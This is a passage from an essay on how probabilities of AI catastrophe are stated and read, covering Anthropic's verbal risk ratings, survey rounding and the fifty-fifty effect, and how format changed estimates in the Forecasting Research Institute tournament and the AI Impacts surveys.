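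The British yardstick would not solve this, because every figure in the example falls under "remote chance". Anthropic would need a scale with several steps below 5%, or it could state a ratio. "About twice as high as for Opus 4.6" would pass the test even if nobody could say what the risk for Opus 4.6 was. The comparison in the April report comes closest to this and leaves out only the size of the increase.

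Some of the ratings also mix likelihood with confidence. A blog post by harshitrathod (2026) lists the ratings in the system card for Mythos Preview, the document Anthropic published to describe the model and its risks. The card rated the catastrophic risk from novel chemical and biological weapons "low with substantial uncertainty". That could mean a best guess of 1% that might be 10%, or a best guess of 4% that might be 6%. American intelligence agencies state confidence separately from likelihood, but the National Intelligence University notes that the same factors affect both measures, which confuses analysts and readers. It adds that critics accuse confidence levels of conveying false precision, even though these levels are also expressed in words rather than numbers.

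### The case for leaving out the number

The UK government also uses words to avoid false precision. It explains that most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look more exact than it is. Anthropic would find it even harder to justify a number, because it has no past catastrophes to count. If it published a figure of 0.3%, people might compare that with the accident rates of aircraft or power stations, which engineers can base on long records.

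Reviewers can also criticize a report usefully when it states risk in words. METR's final review of the October 2025 report, written after Anthropic had revised its draft in response to earlier comments, listed nine minor and three significant issues, all found without a percentage. But METR reserved the label "critical" for issues likely to affect the key conclusion, and it found none. A conclusion as vague as "very low" can stand even after the argument for it has become a good deal weaker. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related complaint in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August edition, where he writes that Anthropic in effect conceded several of his objections but left its conclusions unchanged.

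The objection to false precision applies much more to a single exact figure than to a range. A range such as "between 0.01% and 2%" conveys great uncertainty and still excludes 10%. The British yardstick already offers this compromise, with words in the text and their ranges in a table. Experiments with other official scales suggest that readers would understand the terms better if the range were printed next to each one.

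Anthropic's own reason for giving no numbers, that its staff could not reach a consensus, is weaker. The members of Kent's Board agreed on "serious possibility" while their odds ran from 20% to 80%, and agreement on "very low" could hide estimates that differ by a larger factor. Anthropic could ask its researchers for their estimates and publish them all without choosing among them. If most answered below 0.1% and a few answered 5%, outsiders would know that some of the people closest to the models thought the risk was more than fifty times as high as most of their colleagues did.

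## "Fifty-fifty": when a number is used like a phrase

Anthropic's ratings are phrases without numbers. Survey respondents sometimes do the opposite and write down a number without meaning its exact value. The best-studied example is 50%.

Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, looked at surveys that had asked people for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. The answers had an odd peak at 50. In two studies, the peak appeared when people could write in any number and vanished when they chose from a scale that displayed the possible answers. The scale included 50, so anyone who believed the chance was 50% could still have picked it. The researchers concluded that some people, when given a blank to fill in, write "50" as short for "fifty-fifty", meaning that they have no idea.

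A printed scale removes the peak at 50 but doesn't make anyone better informed. People who would have written "50" have to choose something else, and their new answers may be just as uninformed and harder to spot.

In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 respondents to judge the chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances. Those who answered 50% were more likely than others to say they did not know. Respondents with less education and weaker number skills were more likely to answer 50%, seemingly because they more often did not know the chances.

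The researchers also checked whether the answers that people had labelled "don't know" were less informative. Someone's estimate of their own survival should be related to their age, their illnesses and how often they see a specialist. Those relationships were weaker for the "don't know" answers, so these numbers did contain less information.

### Which questions attract fifties

The Health and Retirement Study, a large US survey of older people, has asked for dozens of probabilities on a scale from 0 to 100. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) reports the answers from 2002 to 2014. The share of answers that are 50 depends heavily on the question.

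| Event | Answered 50 | Gave no number |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual funds worth more next year | 24.7% | 15.7% |
| US economic depression within ten years | 23.4% | 6.9% |
| Living to 75 or more | 21.9% | 3.8% |
| Losing a job within a year | 12.9% | 1.7% |
| Moving into a nursing home | 12.0% | 5.9% |
| Receiving an inheritance within ten years | 4.3% | 3.2% |

These figures cover every answer of 50, including those from people who really thought the odds were even, and 50% is a defensible forecast for mutual funds. Even so, the pattern is roughly what we would expect if people fall back on 50 when they know little. Most people know whether they have a rich and elderly relative, and three quarters of the answers about an inheritance were 0 or 100. Almost a quarter of the answers about the chance of a depression, which few people know much about, were 50. A question about AI catastrophe is much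 more like the one about a depression than the one about an inheritance.

### What the fifties do to an average

Suppose a survey asks 100 people for the chance of a rare disaster. Eighty have thought about it and answer 2%. The other 20 have no idea and answer 50%. The mean is 0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 50%, or 11.6%, although nobody in the group believes anything close to that.

The mean also changes little when the informed people revise their estimates. If good news leads all 80 of them to halve their estimate to 1%, the mean falls only from 11.6% to 10.8%, because the 20 people who have no idea still contribute ten points by answering 50%. For a likely event, the fifties lower the mean instead. If the 80 answer 90%, the mean is 82%.

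The median, the middle answer when all are put in order, is 2% in the original example and 1% after the good news. It is a much better summary here, but it fails once half the group writes 50, and when the answers vary more, even fewer fifties will shift it.

Another remedy is to correct the answers afterwards. *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) attributes the excess to people using "fifty-fifty" as a phrase rather than a number, and discusses redistributing the excess to other values. In the example, an analyst who spread the 20 fifties in proportion to the other answers would recover a mean of 2%. This assumes that people who don't know would have agreed with people who do, and it requires a guess about how many of the fifties were sincere. Asking respondents whether they know, as Bruine de Bruin and Carman did, avoids some of the guessing.

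### How coarsely a person rounds

People round other answers too. In the Health and Retirement Study, answers between 26 and 74 that were not multiples of five made up at most 0.2% of the responses to any question. Such answers were more common near the ends of the scale, reaching 7% of responses to the question about the chance of very large medical bills. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near the ends than in the middle, and only about 5% did the reverse.

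We can't tell from a single "10" how much the speaker has rounded. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari proposed inferring the amount of rounding from the person's answers to other questions, then treating each answer as a range. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari refined the method with more data, an average of 107 answers per person.

They give the example of someone who answers 5, 30, 60 and 85 to four questions about personal finances. The answers near the ends of the scale are multiples of five and those in the middle are multiples of ten, so the method treats this person as rounding to the nearest five near the ends and to the nearest ten in the middle. The 5 becomes a range from 2.5 to 7.5, and the 30 becomes a range from 25 to 35. The method assigns a finer type only when at least two answers are sufficiently fine, so that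 one stray answer doesn't make somebody look too precise.

The table below applies the method to an answer of 10 and to a true belief of 2%. The last column shows how common each type was on questions about the general economy. (The method could not classify about 9% of people near the ends of the scale.)

| Rounding near the ends of the scale | "10" may stand for | A belief of 2% becomes | Share of respondents |
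|---|---|---|---|
| to the nearest 1 | 9.5–10.5% | 2 | 9% |
| to the nearest 5 | 7.5–12.5% | 0 | 25% |
| to the nearest 10 | 5–15% | 0 | 49% |
| uses only 0 and 100 there | (never says 10) | 0 | 8% |

The ranges are deliberately cautious, since a person may round less than the method assumes. If they are about right, the most common type of respondent can say "ten percent" while believing anything from 5% to 15%. Rounding can also make a small disagreement look large. Two such respondents who believe 14% and 16% would answer 10 and 20, and a journalist could report that one thinks the danger is twice as great.

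Rounding to tens creates a worse problem for a belief of 2%. The rounded answer is 0, the same as for one in a million. But many people who think a disaster has a 2% chance will not want to say zero, because it sounds like a promise that the disaster won't happen. Their next available answer is 10, which is five times what they believe.

One survey in India forced this choice on people. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* describes how the survey had respondents show a probability by moving up to ten beans onto a plate. The researchers accepted rounding to the nearest 10% to make the task easier. Respondents heard that an empty plate meant they were sure, so a person with a belief of 2% had to choose between certainty and one bean. If 100 people all believed 2%, the group's average could come out anywhere from 0% to 10%, depending on how many of them disliked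 the empty plate. An ordinary percentage scale allows an answer of 2, but somebody who thinks in tens faces the same choice on it. (A scale of odds leaves more room for small chances.)

The interview setting also affects rounding. *Video in Survey Interviews* reports that more people gave at least one rounded answer to a live interviewer over video than in a web survey. The questions were general numerical ones, so the result may not hold for probabilities. If it does, a researcher giving a p(doom) probably rounds more on a podcast than on a form.

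Why people round is still unclear. Giustinelli and colleagues say that their data cannot distinguish people who simplify a definite belief from people who round because their belief is vague. They recommend letting respondents answer with a range if they prefer. *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys* (Gouret, 2016) used a special question format to estimate the extent of rounding and found gross rounding in most answers of 50 percent and in many answers at other multiples of ten.

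### The same number can alarm or reassure

Even when listeners know the exact number, they can interpret it in different ways. Flugstad and Windschitl (2003), in *The Influence of Reasons on Interpretations of Probability Forecasts*, point out that someone who hears of an "18% chance" cannot tell whether the speaker is drawing attention to a possibility, expressing a doubt, or neither. The directionality of a verbal phrase usually makes this clear. Teigen (2025), in *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, says that a 20% chance of a new pandemic within ten years sounds alarming, but an 80% chance of no pandemic sounds reassuring.

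A number therefore gets much of its direction from its context. Windschitl and Weber (1999), in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, showed this with precise forecasts from experts. In one study, participants read about a woman with a blood condition whose doctor gave her a 30% chance of catching a disease related to malaria on an upcoming trip. On a scale without numbers, participants who read that she was going to India rated her catching the disease as more certain than did those who read that she was going to Hawaii.

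The doctor's 30% already took the destination into account, so the destination should have made no difference. Windschitl and Weber's explanation is that malaria fits people's picture of India but not their picture of Hawaii. Their later experiments indicated that this sense of fit can change how certain an event feels, separately from how common people believe it is. Decades of films about murderous machines could have the same effect on how people read a forecast about AI, although these studies did not include any AI forecasts.

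Comparisons can change how large a probability feels. In a 2002 experiment that Flugstad and Windschitl describe, participants read that a disease affected 12% of women. They saw women as more vulnerable to it if the figure for men was 4% than if it was 20%. Similarly, a 10% chance of AI catastrophe will probably sound worse beside a 1% chance of nuclear war than beside a colleague's 50% estimate for AI catastrophe.

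The reasons given with a forecast have an even larger effect. In Flugstad and Windschitl's first experiment, 126 students imagined needing surgery. The doctor listed five factors, either four good and one bad or the reverse, and then said that "given all these factors" the chance of failure was 10% or 20%. The students rated their optimism from 1 to 9.

| Reasons the doctor gave | 10% chance of failure | 20% chance of failure |
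|---|---|---|
| Mostly good | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Mostly bad | 5.9 | 5.5 |

Doubling the risk lowered optimism by about half a point. Replacing good reasons with bad ones lowered it by more than a full point, even though the doctor's forecast already took the reasons into account. Students with good reasons and a 20% risk were on average more optimistic than students with bad reasons and a 10% risk, though that difference could be due to chance.

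Each student saw only one forecast. The experiment shows that a single unfamiliar percentage is hard to judge by itself, not that people ignore numbers, since somebody who saw both forecasts would surely notice that 20% is worse than 10%. Most people who read about p(doom) are in the same position as the students. Listeners may be more frightened by a speaker who spends an hour on how AI could escape control and ends with "ten percent" than by one who spends the hour on safeguards and ends with "twenty".

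How people react to an estimate also depends on earlier estimates. Sam Maglio and Evan Polman told passers-by that the chance of an extinction was 30%, and asked how close it felt. Pacific Standard's *How Changing Predictions Affect Our Decision-Making* reports that the extinction felt 36% closer to people who had heard that the estimate had risen to 30% than to those who had heard that it had fallen to 30%. A forecaster whose p(doom) rises to 30% may therefore alarm people more than one whose p(doom) falls to 30%.

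### How listeners recognise a number that isn't literal

A person who says a kettle "cost ten thousand dollars" does not expect to be believed. In 2014, Justine Kao and colleagues published a model of how listeners understand such remarks. *(RSA)²* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues, 2025) describes the model and the data behind it, which cover the prices of kettles, laptops and watches.

The basic version of this kind of model has three steps. An imagined listener takes every word literally. A speaker chooses the words that would best lead that listener to the intended meaning. The actual listener then infers what the speaker meant, considering both which meaning would explain the choice of words and how plausible that meaning was to begin with. This version can never produce exaggeration, because it gives no weight to any meaning that the words literally rule out. If the speaker says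 a kettle cost ten thousand dollars, the listener has to conclude that it did.

Kao and colleagues solved this by having the listener in their model infer the speaker's feelings along with the price. Kettles almost never cost ten thousand dollars, so the best explanation is that this one cost much less and the speaker is annoyed about the price. To build and test the model, the researchers asked 30 people what prices and feelings they expected, and 120 people how they interpreted remarks about prices.

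Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues replaced the emotion in the earlier model with the way of speaking. The listener in their model considers whether the speaker is being literal, exaggerating, understating, or rounding, and weights the interpretations by how likely each way of speaking is. Their model matched people's interpretations about as well as the earlier one, or better.

The same calculation works for "ten percent". Imagine a regular reader of AI safety forums who hears it from a researcher. The reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the researcher means exactly 10%, a 50% chance that it is a rounded figure for something between 5% and 15%, and a 40% chance that it only means "take this seriously". In the last case, the reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the researcher's credence happens to fall between 5% and 15% anyway. The reader should then be 0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.30, or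 72%, sure that the researcher's credence is in that range. A newspaper reader who has never met the non-literal use gives it no weight, and is 100% sure. (All these inputs are invented.)

The kettle example also shows why the newspaper reader is unlikely to notice the mistake. People know roughly what kettles cost, so they recognize that the literal meaning is absurd and look for another. Hardly anyone has a comparable idea of what probability an AI researcher might assign to catastrophe. Because ten percent is a possible credence, nothing in the sentence prompts a listener to look for another meaning.

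Listeners can better tell what a speaker means when the number is oddly exact. Kao and colleagues used pairs of prices such as 50 and 51 dollars, and a person who says "51" presumably means exactly that. The essay that put the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6% gives readers the same reason to take the figure as exact, whether or not its author could defend the decimal.

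### Rounding is not the same as having no belief

A round number can still reflect a real, if coarse, belief. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project mostly gave round numbers too, although they knew their accuracy would be scored. Bruine de Bruin and Carman's results also suggest this, because the numbers that people called good estimates were more strongly related to their health and age.

The evidence about 50 also doesn't transfer directly to 10. English speakers use "fifty-fifty" to say that they don't know, and the number 50 has taken on that meaning. There is no similar everyday phrase for "ten percent."

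One small study suggests that 10% may be a figure people naturally choose when they want to call a risk high. In *Responses to provision of personalised cancer risk information*, interviewers asked members of the public what chance of cancer they would consider high. The answers ranged from 0.5% to 60%, and the most common was 10%, given by seven people. More than half of those interviewed were unclear about why they had chosen their number. They were giving a threshold for high risk rather than estimating their own risk. Still, someone who has no estimate of the risk from AI but wants to say it is high could easily arrive at the same figure.

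Researchers could test whether "ten percent" has become a phrase like "fifty-fifty" by borrowing Bruine de Bruin and Carman's follow-up question. After giving a probability of AI catastrophe, respondents would say whether it was a good estimate or whether they did not know the chances. If people who answered 10% chose "don't know" much more often than people who answered 5% or 20%, that would be good evidence that they were using the number as a phrase. If they chose it about equally often, the 10% answers would look like ordinary rounding.

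## Two percent or one in thirty million: one public asked in two ways

In a survey attached to a 2022 forecasting tournament, college graduates gave a median of 2% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers then showed the same group examples of rare events and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". This change in how they asked the question lowered the median by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

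### The tournament and its public survey

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They first made forecasts in private, then debated them online for months. The institute hoped that the two groups would persuade each other, and it offered cash prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful.

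Superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed widely about AI after debating it. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the figures in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' fell from 6% to 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high, down from twelve times. Karger doubts that the debate caused the change, since news about AI at the time may also have reassured the experts.

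For comparison, the institute asked 912 college graduates, recruited online, some of the same questions. They came largely from the UK and the US, according to a summary Williams wrote with the institute. The table shows the medians for 2100, including those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

| Group and format | Extinction from any cause | Extinction caused by AI |
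|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, in percent | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, in percent | 5% | 2% |
| Experts on the risk in question, in percent | 6% | 3% |
| Public, "1 in X" after examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

Without the last row, the public's answers would seem to mildly support those of the superforecasters and experts, because they fall between the two. Karger first wondered whether the institute had learned anything from those two groups that it couldn't have learned from random people on the internet.

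In the follow-up, respondents saw the probabilities of ten events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then filled in X to give a "1-in-X chance" of each disaster happening by 2100.

The median estimate for extinction by AI fell from 2 percent, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. Compared with the lightning example, the first AI median makes extinction by AI 6,000 times as likely as a particular person's death by lightning, and the second makes it one hundredth as likely.

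A government that weighed costs against benefits would reach very different decisions depending on which figure it used. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 30 million amounts to about 270.

The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second, so the ratio hardly changed. Ratios between medians don't show what any individual thought, but respondents may have had a fairly stable idea of how AI compares with other dangers and almost no idea of how large the danger is.

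### Examples and format changed together

Unlike respondents to the first survey, those in the follow-up saw examples and answered in a new format. Separating the effects of these two changes requires medians for all four combinations of examples and format, but the published medians for AI cover only two.

| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percent | 2% | no figure |
| "1 in X" | no figure | 1 in 30 million |

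If people who answered in the "1 in X" format without examples also gave about 1 in 50, the examples would explain the drop. If they gave 1 in 30 million, the format would explain it. The two might also work only in combination, for example if people need both a reminder of how rare some events are and a convenient way to write such small chances. (The same people also answered for a second time, so some may simply have reconsidered, although this is unlikely to account for a factor of 600,000.)

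Commenters on the institute's announcement disagreed about which change mattered more. One suspected the examples, because many had tiny probabilities. Another expected the drop to persist with hardly any examples, because people usually see odds used for very unlikely events, such as winning a lottery, and percentages used for events like elections, where the chances run from about 5% to 95%. The first commenter proposed a test in which one group would see the chance of dying by lightning written as "0.0003%" and answer in percent. Another group would see everyday examples, such as rolling a five with a die (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100), and answer in odds.

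The format itself has some influence, because it makes certain answers easier to write. In the "1 in X" format, a respondent can make a probability ten times smaller by adding a zero, whereas writing 1 in 30 million as a percentage takes "0.0000033%". Large probabilities are awkward in the odds format, since no whole number X gives an answer between "1 in 2" and "1 in 1", which is certainty. But people gave very small answers in the percentage format too. The public's median for extinction by AI before 2030 was 0.001%.

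Earlier experiments on other hazards did vary the two factors separately. Persoskie and Downs (2015), in *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*, asked people to estimate the likelihood of rare hazards on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". Some respondents also saw the likelihoods of other risks for comparison. The scale strongly affected the estimates, and the comparisons did not reduce that effect. The comparisons did make people less likely to grossly overestimate rare events, and had less effect on estimates of more common hazards.

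So both changes in the institute's follow-up probably helped cause the drop, although these experiments cannot show how much each contributed. Persoskie and Downs also found no evidence that comparisons made people's numbers agree better with their ratings of the same risks on other scales. People who have seen a list of examples spread their answers over a wider range, but those answers are not clearly better measures of what they think.

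### Anchoring, unfamiliarity or one attitude in two notations

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. One commenter on the announcement took the survey as very strong evidence of anchoring, and pointed out that it works in both directions. Examples such as 1 in 10 million pull answers down, but a percentage scale suggests numbers between 1 and 99 and may have pulled the original answers up. On this account, there is no particular reason to treat either median as what the public really believes.

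Karger puts more weight on people's unfamiliarity with small numbers. He suggests that when people state a low probability, they often do not know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) gives older evidence for a bias of this sort. People in that study tended to overestimate how often rare causes of death occur and underestimate common ones. If respondents made the same error about extinction, they learned from the examples how the low end of the scale works, and their second answer is the better one.

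But that conclusion assumes that extinction by AI is a rare event, like death by lightning. Researchers can call an estimate of lightning deaths too high because they have counted the deaths. Nobody has a count for AI catastrophe, so showing people a list of rare accidents may correct their estimates or make them far too low.

The size of the drop is also compatible with people having no particular number in mind either time. A commenter on the announcement suggests that some respondents want to say extinction by AI is "possible, but extremely unlikely", and express this with very different numbers in percent and in odds. To this commenter, 0.1% feels like a low estimate and 1 in 1,000 like a high one, although they are the same probability. Someone who shares this impression and wants to sound equally dismissive in both formats would have to give a much smaller probability in odds.

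Karger describes a later test that supports this explanation for at least some respondents. Critics could object that people give tiny probabilities because they have just been shown tiny probabilities, so the institute removed the lowest examples from the list and asked again. Several respondents then chose the lowest number left. A shorter list would not have changed a settled belief of 1 in 30 million, so they seem to have meant "as unlikely as anything you have shown me". Karger accepts that they might have meant that the risk is very low, but also thinks they might be badly calibrated. Several respondents are not necessarily a majority, so this explanation may not account for most of the drop.

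A similar habit can produce high numbers. Karger recalls a New York Times podcast in which journalists asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. In his paraphrase, she said that she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk, then gave about 15%. He treats this as an example of how smart people can be miscalibrated about unlikely events. She may equally have chosen 15% simply because it sounded low to her. A listener who heard only the figure would have thought she was very worried.

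Other surveys suggest that the public has no settled figure in percent either. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports that in its earlier survey of Americans, the median estimate for extinction by AI before 2100 was about 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending an event at Harvard chose from ranges, and their median answer before the event was 40–60%. That question also covered permanent loss of human control, and people who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, so the use of ranges may not be the main reason the figure was high.

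### Whether experts would have moved as far

If a new format lowered the experts' 3% by a factor of 600,000, the estimate would become 1 in 20 million. A member of the institute's staff, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, thought the format probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public. Most of the experts already had views on the subject, so the question could influence their answers less. Superforecasters are more used to reasoning with probabilities, so a switch from percent to odds should be less likely to mislead them.

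The commenter who had raised the problem agreed with both points but replied that "less affected" could still mean greatly affected. If the new format lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000, both groups' estimates would have changed much less than the public's. But the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000, so the experts would appear slightly less worried than the superforecasters. In September 2024 Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the comparison on superforecasters or domain experts, though it might do so.

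The superforecasters' answers give some support to the staff member's argument. Even when they answered in percent, their highest estimate for extinction by AI before 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero estimate, so some of them used extremely small numbers without needing a list of examples. The median of 0.38% doesn't show this, or what the superforecasters near the median would have said in another format.

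An expert who already had a view may not have carefully considered the probability. Karger recalls that one expert in the tournament based a forecast on figures in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster objected that this was only one philosopher's opinion. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup, where people often discuss the risk of extinction from AI. An expert who had picked up a percentage there might give the same answer in any format by converting it to odds. Passing the test would then not show that the expert had worked out a probability.

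A later project by the institute provides better evidence that some people's figures are real credences. It brought together 22 people, some of whom were worried about AI and put the risk by 2100 at about 25%, while the others were sceptical and put it at 0.1%. After they had spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject, the two groups' estimates were hardly any closer. But the sceptics said their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator concluded by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They gave that finding only about a 1% chance, which fits with their low overall figure. A person who uses 0.1% just to mean "very unlikely" would have no reason to connect it to other probabilities in this way. Even so, this shows only that the sceptics' numbers are consistent with each other, and all of them might have been lower if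 the sceptics had answered in odds.

### Later work on small probabilities

In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Morris, 2023), the institute notes that people usually treat very small chances as zero, but give them too much weight when asked about them. If this happens with extinction, asking about it raises the estimate. The institute planned to test whether good forecasters give consistent answers about tiny probabilities, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where researchers know the true chances. It also wanted to try asking only for comparisons, such as whether a disaster is more or less likely than being struck by lightning.

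A reader, Stan Pinsent, suggested asking in steps. Respondents would first choose a range for the chance, such as 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. This would make them think about the order of magnitude without a list of accidents, though the first range offered could also become an anchor. Another reader, Vasco Grilo, proposed asking about intermediate disasters. The tournament's extinction questions concerned a fall in world population to 5,000, which would kill 99.99994% of people. Grilo suspects that many forecasters were instead thinking of disasters that kill between 99% and 99.99%, which would leave up to 80 million survivors and are presumably more likely.

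By September 2024 the institute was also running a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, to find which way of asking for probabilities brought people's estimates closest to the truth. It asked about events whose probabilities researchers can check, such as death from lightning or a falling refrigerator. Karger said that some formats were producing more accurate answers, but that only a few hundred people had taken part and the result might not last.

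A design from a related study could also separate the effect of changing the format from the effect of answering a second time. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), 1,147 people answered two sets of forecasting questions at the start and again in the fifth survey, with the formats reversed. A version for AI risk could randomly assign experts to answer in percent first or odds first, with or without examples. The study's questions were about quantities, not rare disasters, so it doesn't show how such an experiment would turn out.

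Short-range accuracy has not settled which of the tournament's figures to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the first 38 questions with known outcomes. The public did far worse, and its typical score would have ranked near the third percentile of tournament participants. But accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-term risk. AI also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

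The public's poor record is a reason to give little weight to either of its medians as a forecast, but it doesn't show whether the experts' 3% would change if the question were asked in a different format. When the institute published these results, after the Olympiad of July 2025, it still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts among its forthcoming work. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also acknowledge limits to how well even skilled forecasters can anticipate rare or unprecedented events.

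## "Half of AI researchers say ten percent": from survey question to headline

The best-known claim about what experts think of AI risk is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. It came from the answers that 162 people gave to one survey question in the summer of 2022, not from the tournament. Speakers and journalists have repeated it since, usually leaving out part of the question.

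### What the survey asked

AI Impacts, a research organisation, surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and every year from 2022 to 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 results. In 2022, AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17%) took part. In 2023, it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published the year before in any of six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15%) took part.

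Two kinds of question mentioned extinction. In the first, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The best was "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the example, and the worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example (AI Impacts, *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, 2023).

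The second kind asked about extinction directly. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives three versions. Each begins "What probability do you put on" and names the same event, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause is "future AI advances" in the first version and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the second. The third, which AI Impacts added in 2023, repeats the first with "within the next 100 years" at the end. A computer assigned the versions at random, and nobody saw more than one.

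| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar, from AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | under 50% |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar, from inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 50% |
| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 51% |
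| Extinction or similar, from AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 41% |

(Grace and colleagues write "at least" 10% in some places and "greater than" 10% in others. The first must be right, because if 51% of people had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10% too.)

The answers to the three direct versions are not fully consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second version describes a narrower event than the first and should get a lower probability, but its median was higher in both years. In 2023 the underlying difference was small and could be due to chance, since 51% of the random group asked the second version gave at least 10%, compared with 47% of the group asked the first. The medians look far apart only because few people chose a number between 5% and 10%.

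The averages differ more. In 2023 respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a mean probability of 9%, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 16.2% for the first direct version. One would expect the 9% to be the larger figure, because extremely bad outcomes should include extinction and the 9% was conditional on high-level machine intelligence existing. A weaker AI could also cause extinction, though, for example by helping someone build a weapon. Perhaps people who have to divide 100% among five outcomes think harder about the other four than people who fill in a single blank.

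This difference is less than a factor of two, whereas a new format and a list of examples lowered the public's estimate by a factor of 600,000. But nobody has published a test of that format on AI researchers. Grace and colleagues concede that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, although quantitative training may protect them. Wording does affect researchers' answers to other questions. In 2023 they expected machines to be able to outperform people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks.

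The AI Impacts *FAQ*, written after the 2023 results came out in a journal in October 2025, still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon". Grace had told a reader the same in July 2025 (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). The figures that people still quote from this series therefore describe opinion in October 2023 at the latest.

### What a median of 5% means

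Suppose nine researchers answer the extinction question with 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 30 and 50 percent. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is 108 divided by 9, or 12%. Five of the nine (56%) gave at least 5%, and four (44%) gave at least 10%. All four figures correctly describe the same answers, and they are not far from the real results.

"Five percent of researchers expect AI to wipe us out" is false for this group, because nobody in it thinks extinction is more likely than not. The sentence treats the median, which is a probability that one person gave, as a share of people. AI Impacts warned against this reading in 2023 and pointed out that it would be much less alarming than the real result.

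"Scientists put the chance at 5%" is wrong in a different way, because it implies an agreement that doesn't exist. Only one of the nine said 5%, while four said 2% or less and four said 10% or more. Calling 5% the median answer would be fair if the reader also learns how far apart the answers were.

Now suppose that the researcher in the middle changes from 5% to 10%. The mean rises only from 12% to about 12.6%, but the median doubles, and most of the group now sees at least a 10% chance of extinction. "The median is 5%" and "half of them say ten percent" sound very different, but they can describe groups that differ in one person's answer. When answers bunch at round numbers, a campaigner and a sceptic can each choose a true summary that suits them.

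### The talk, the essay and the airplane

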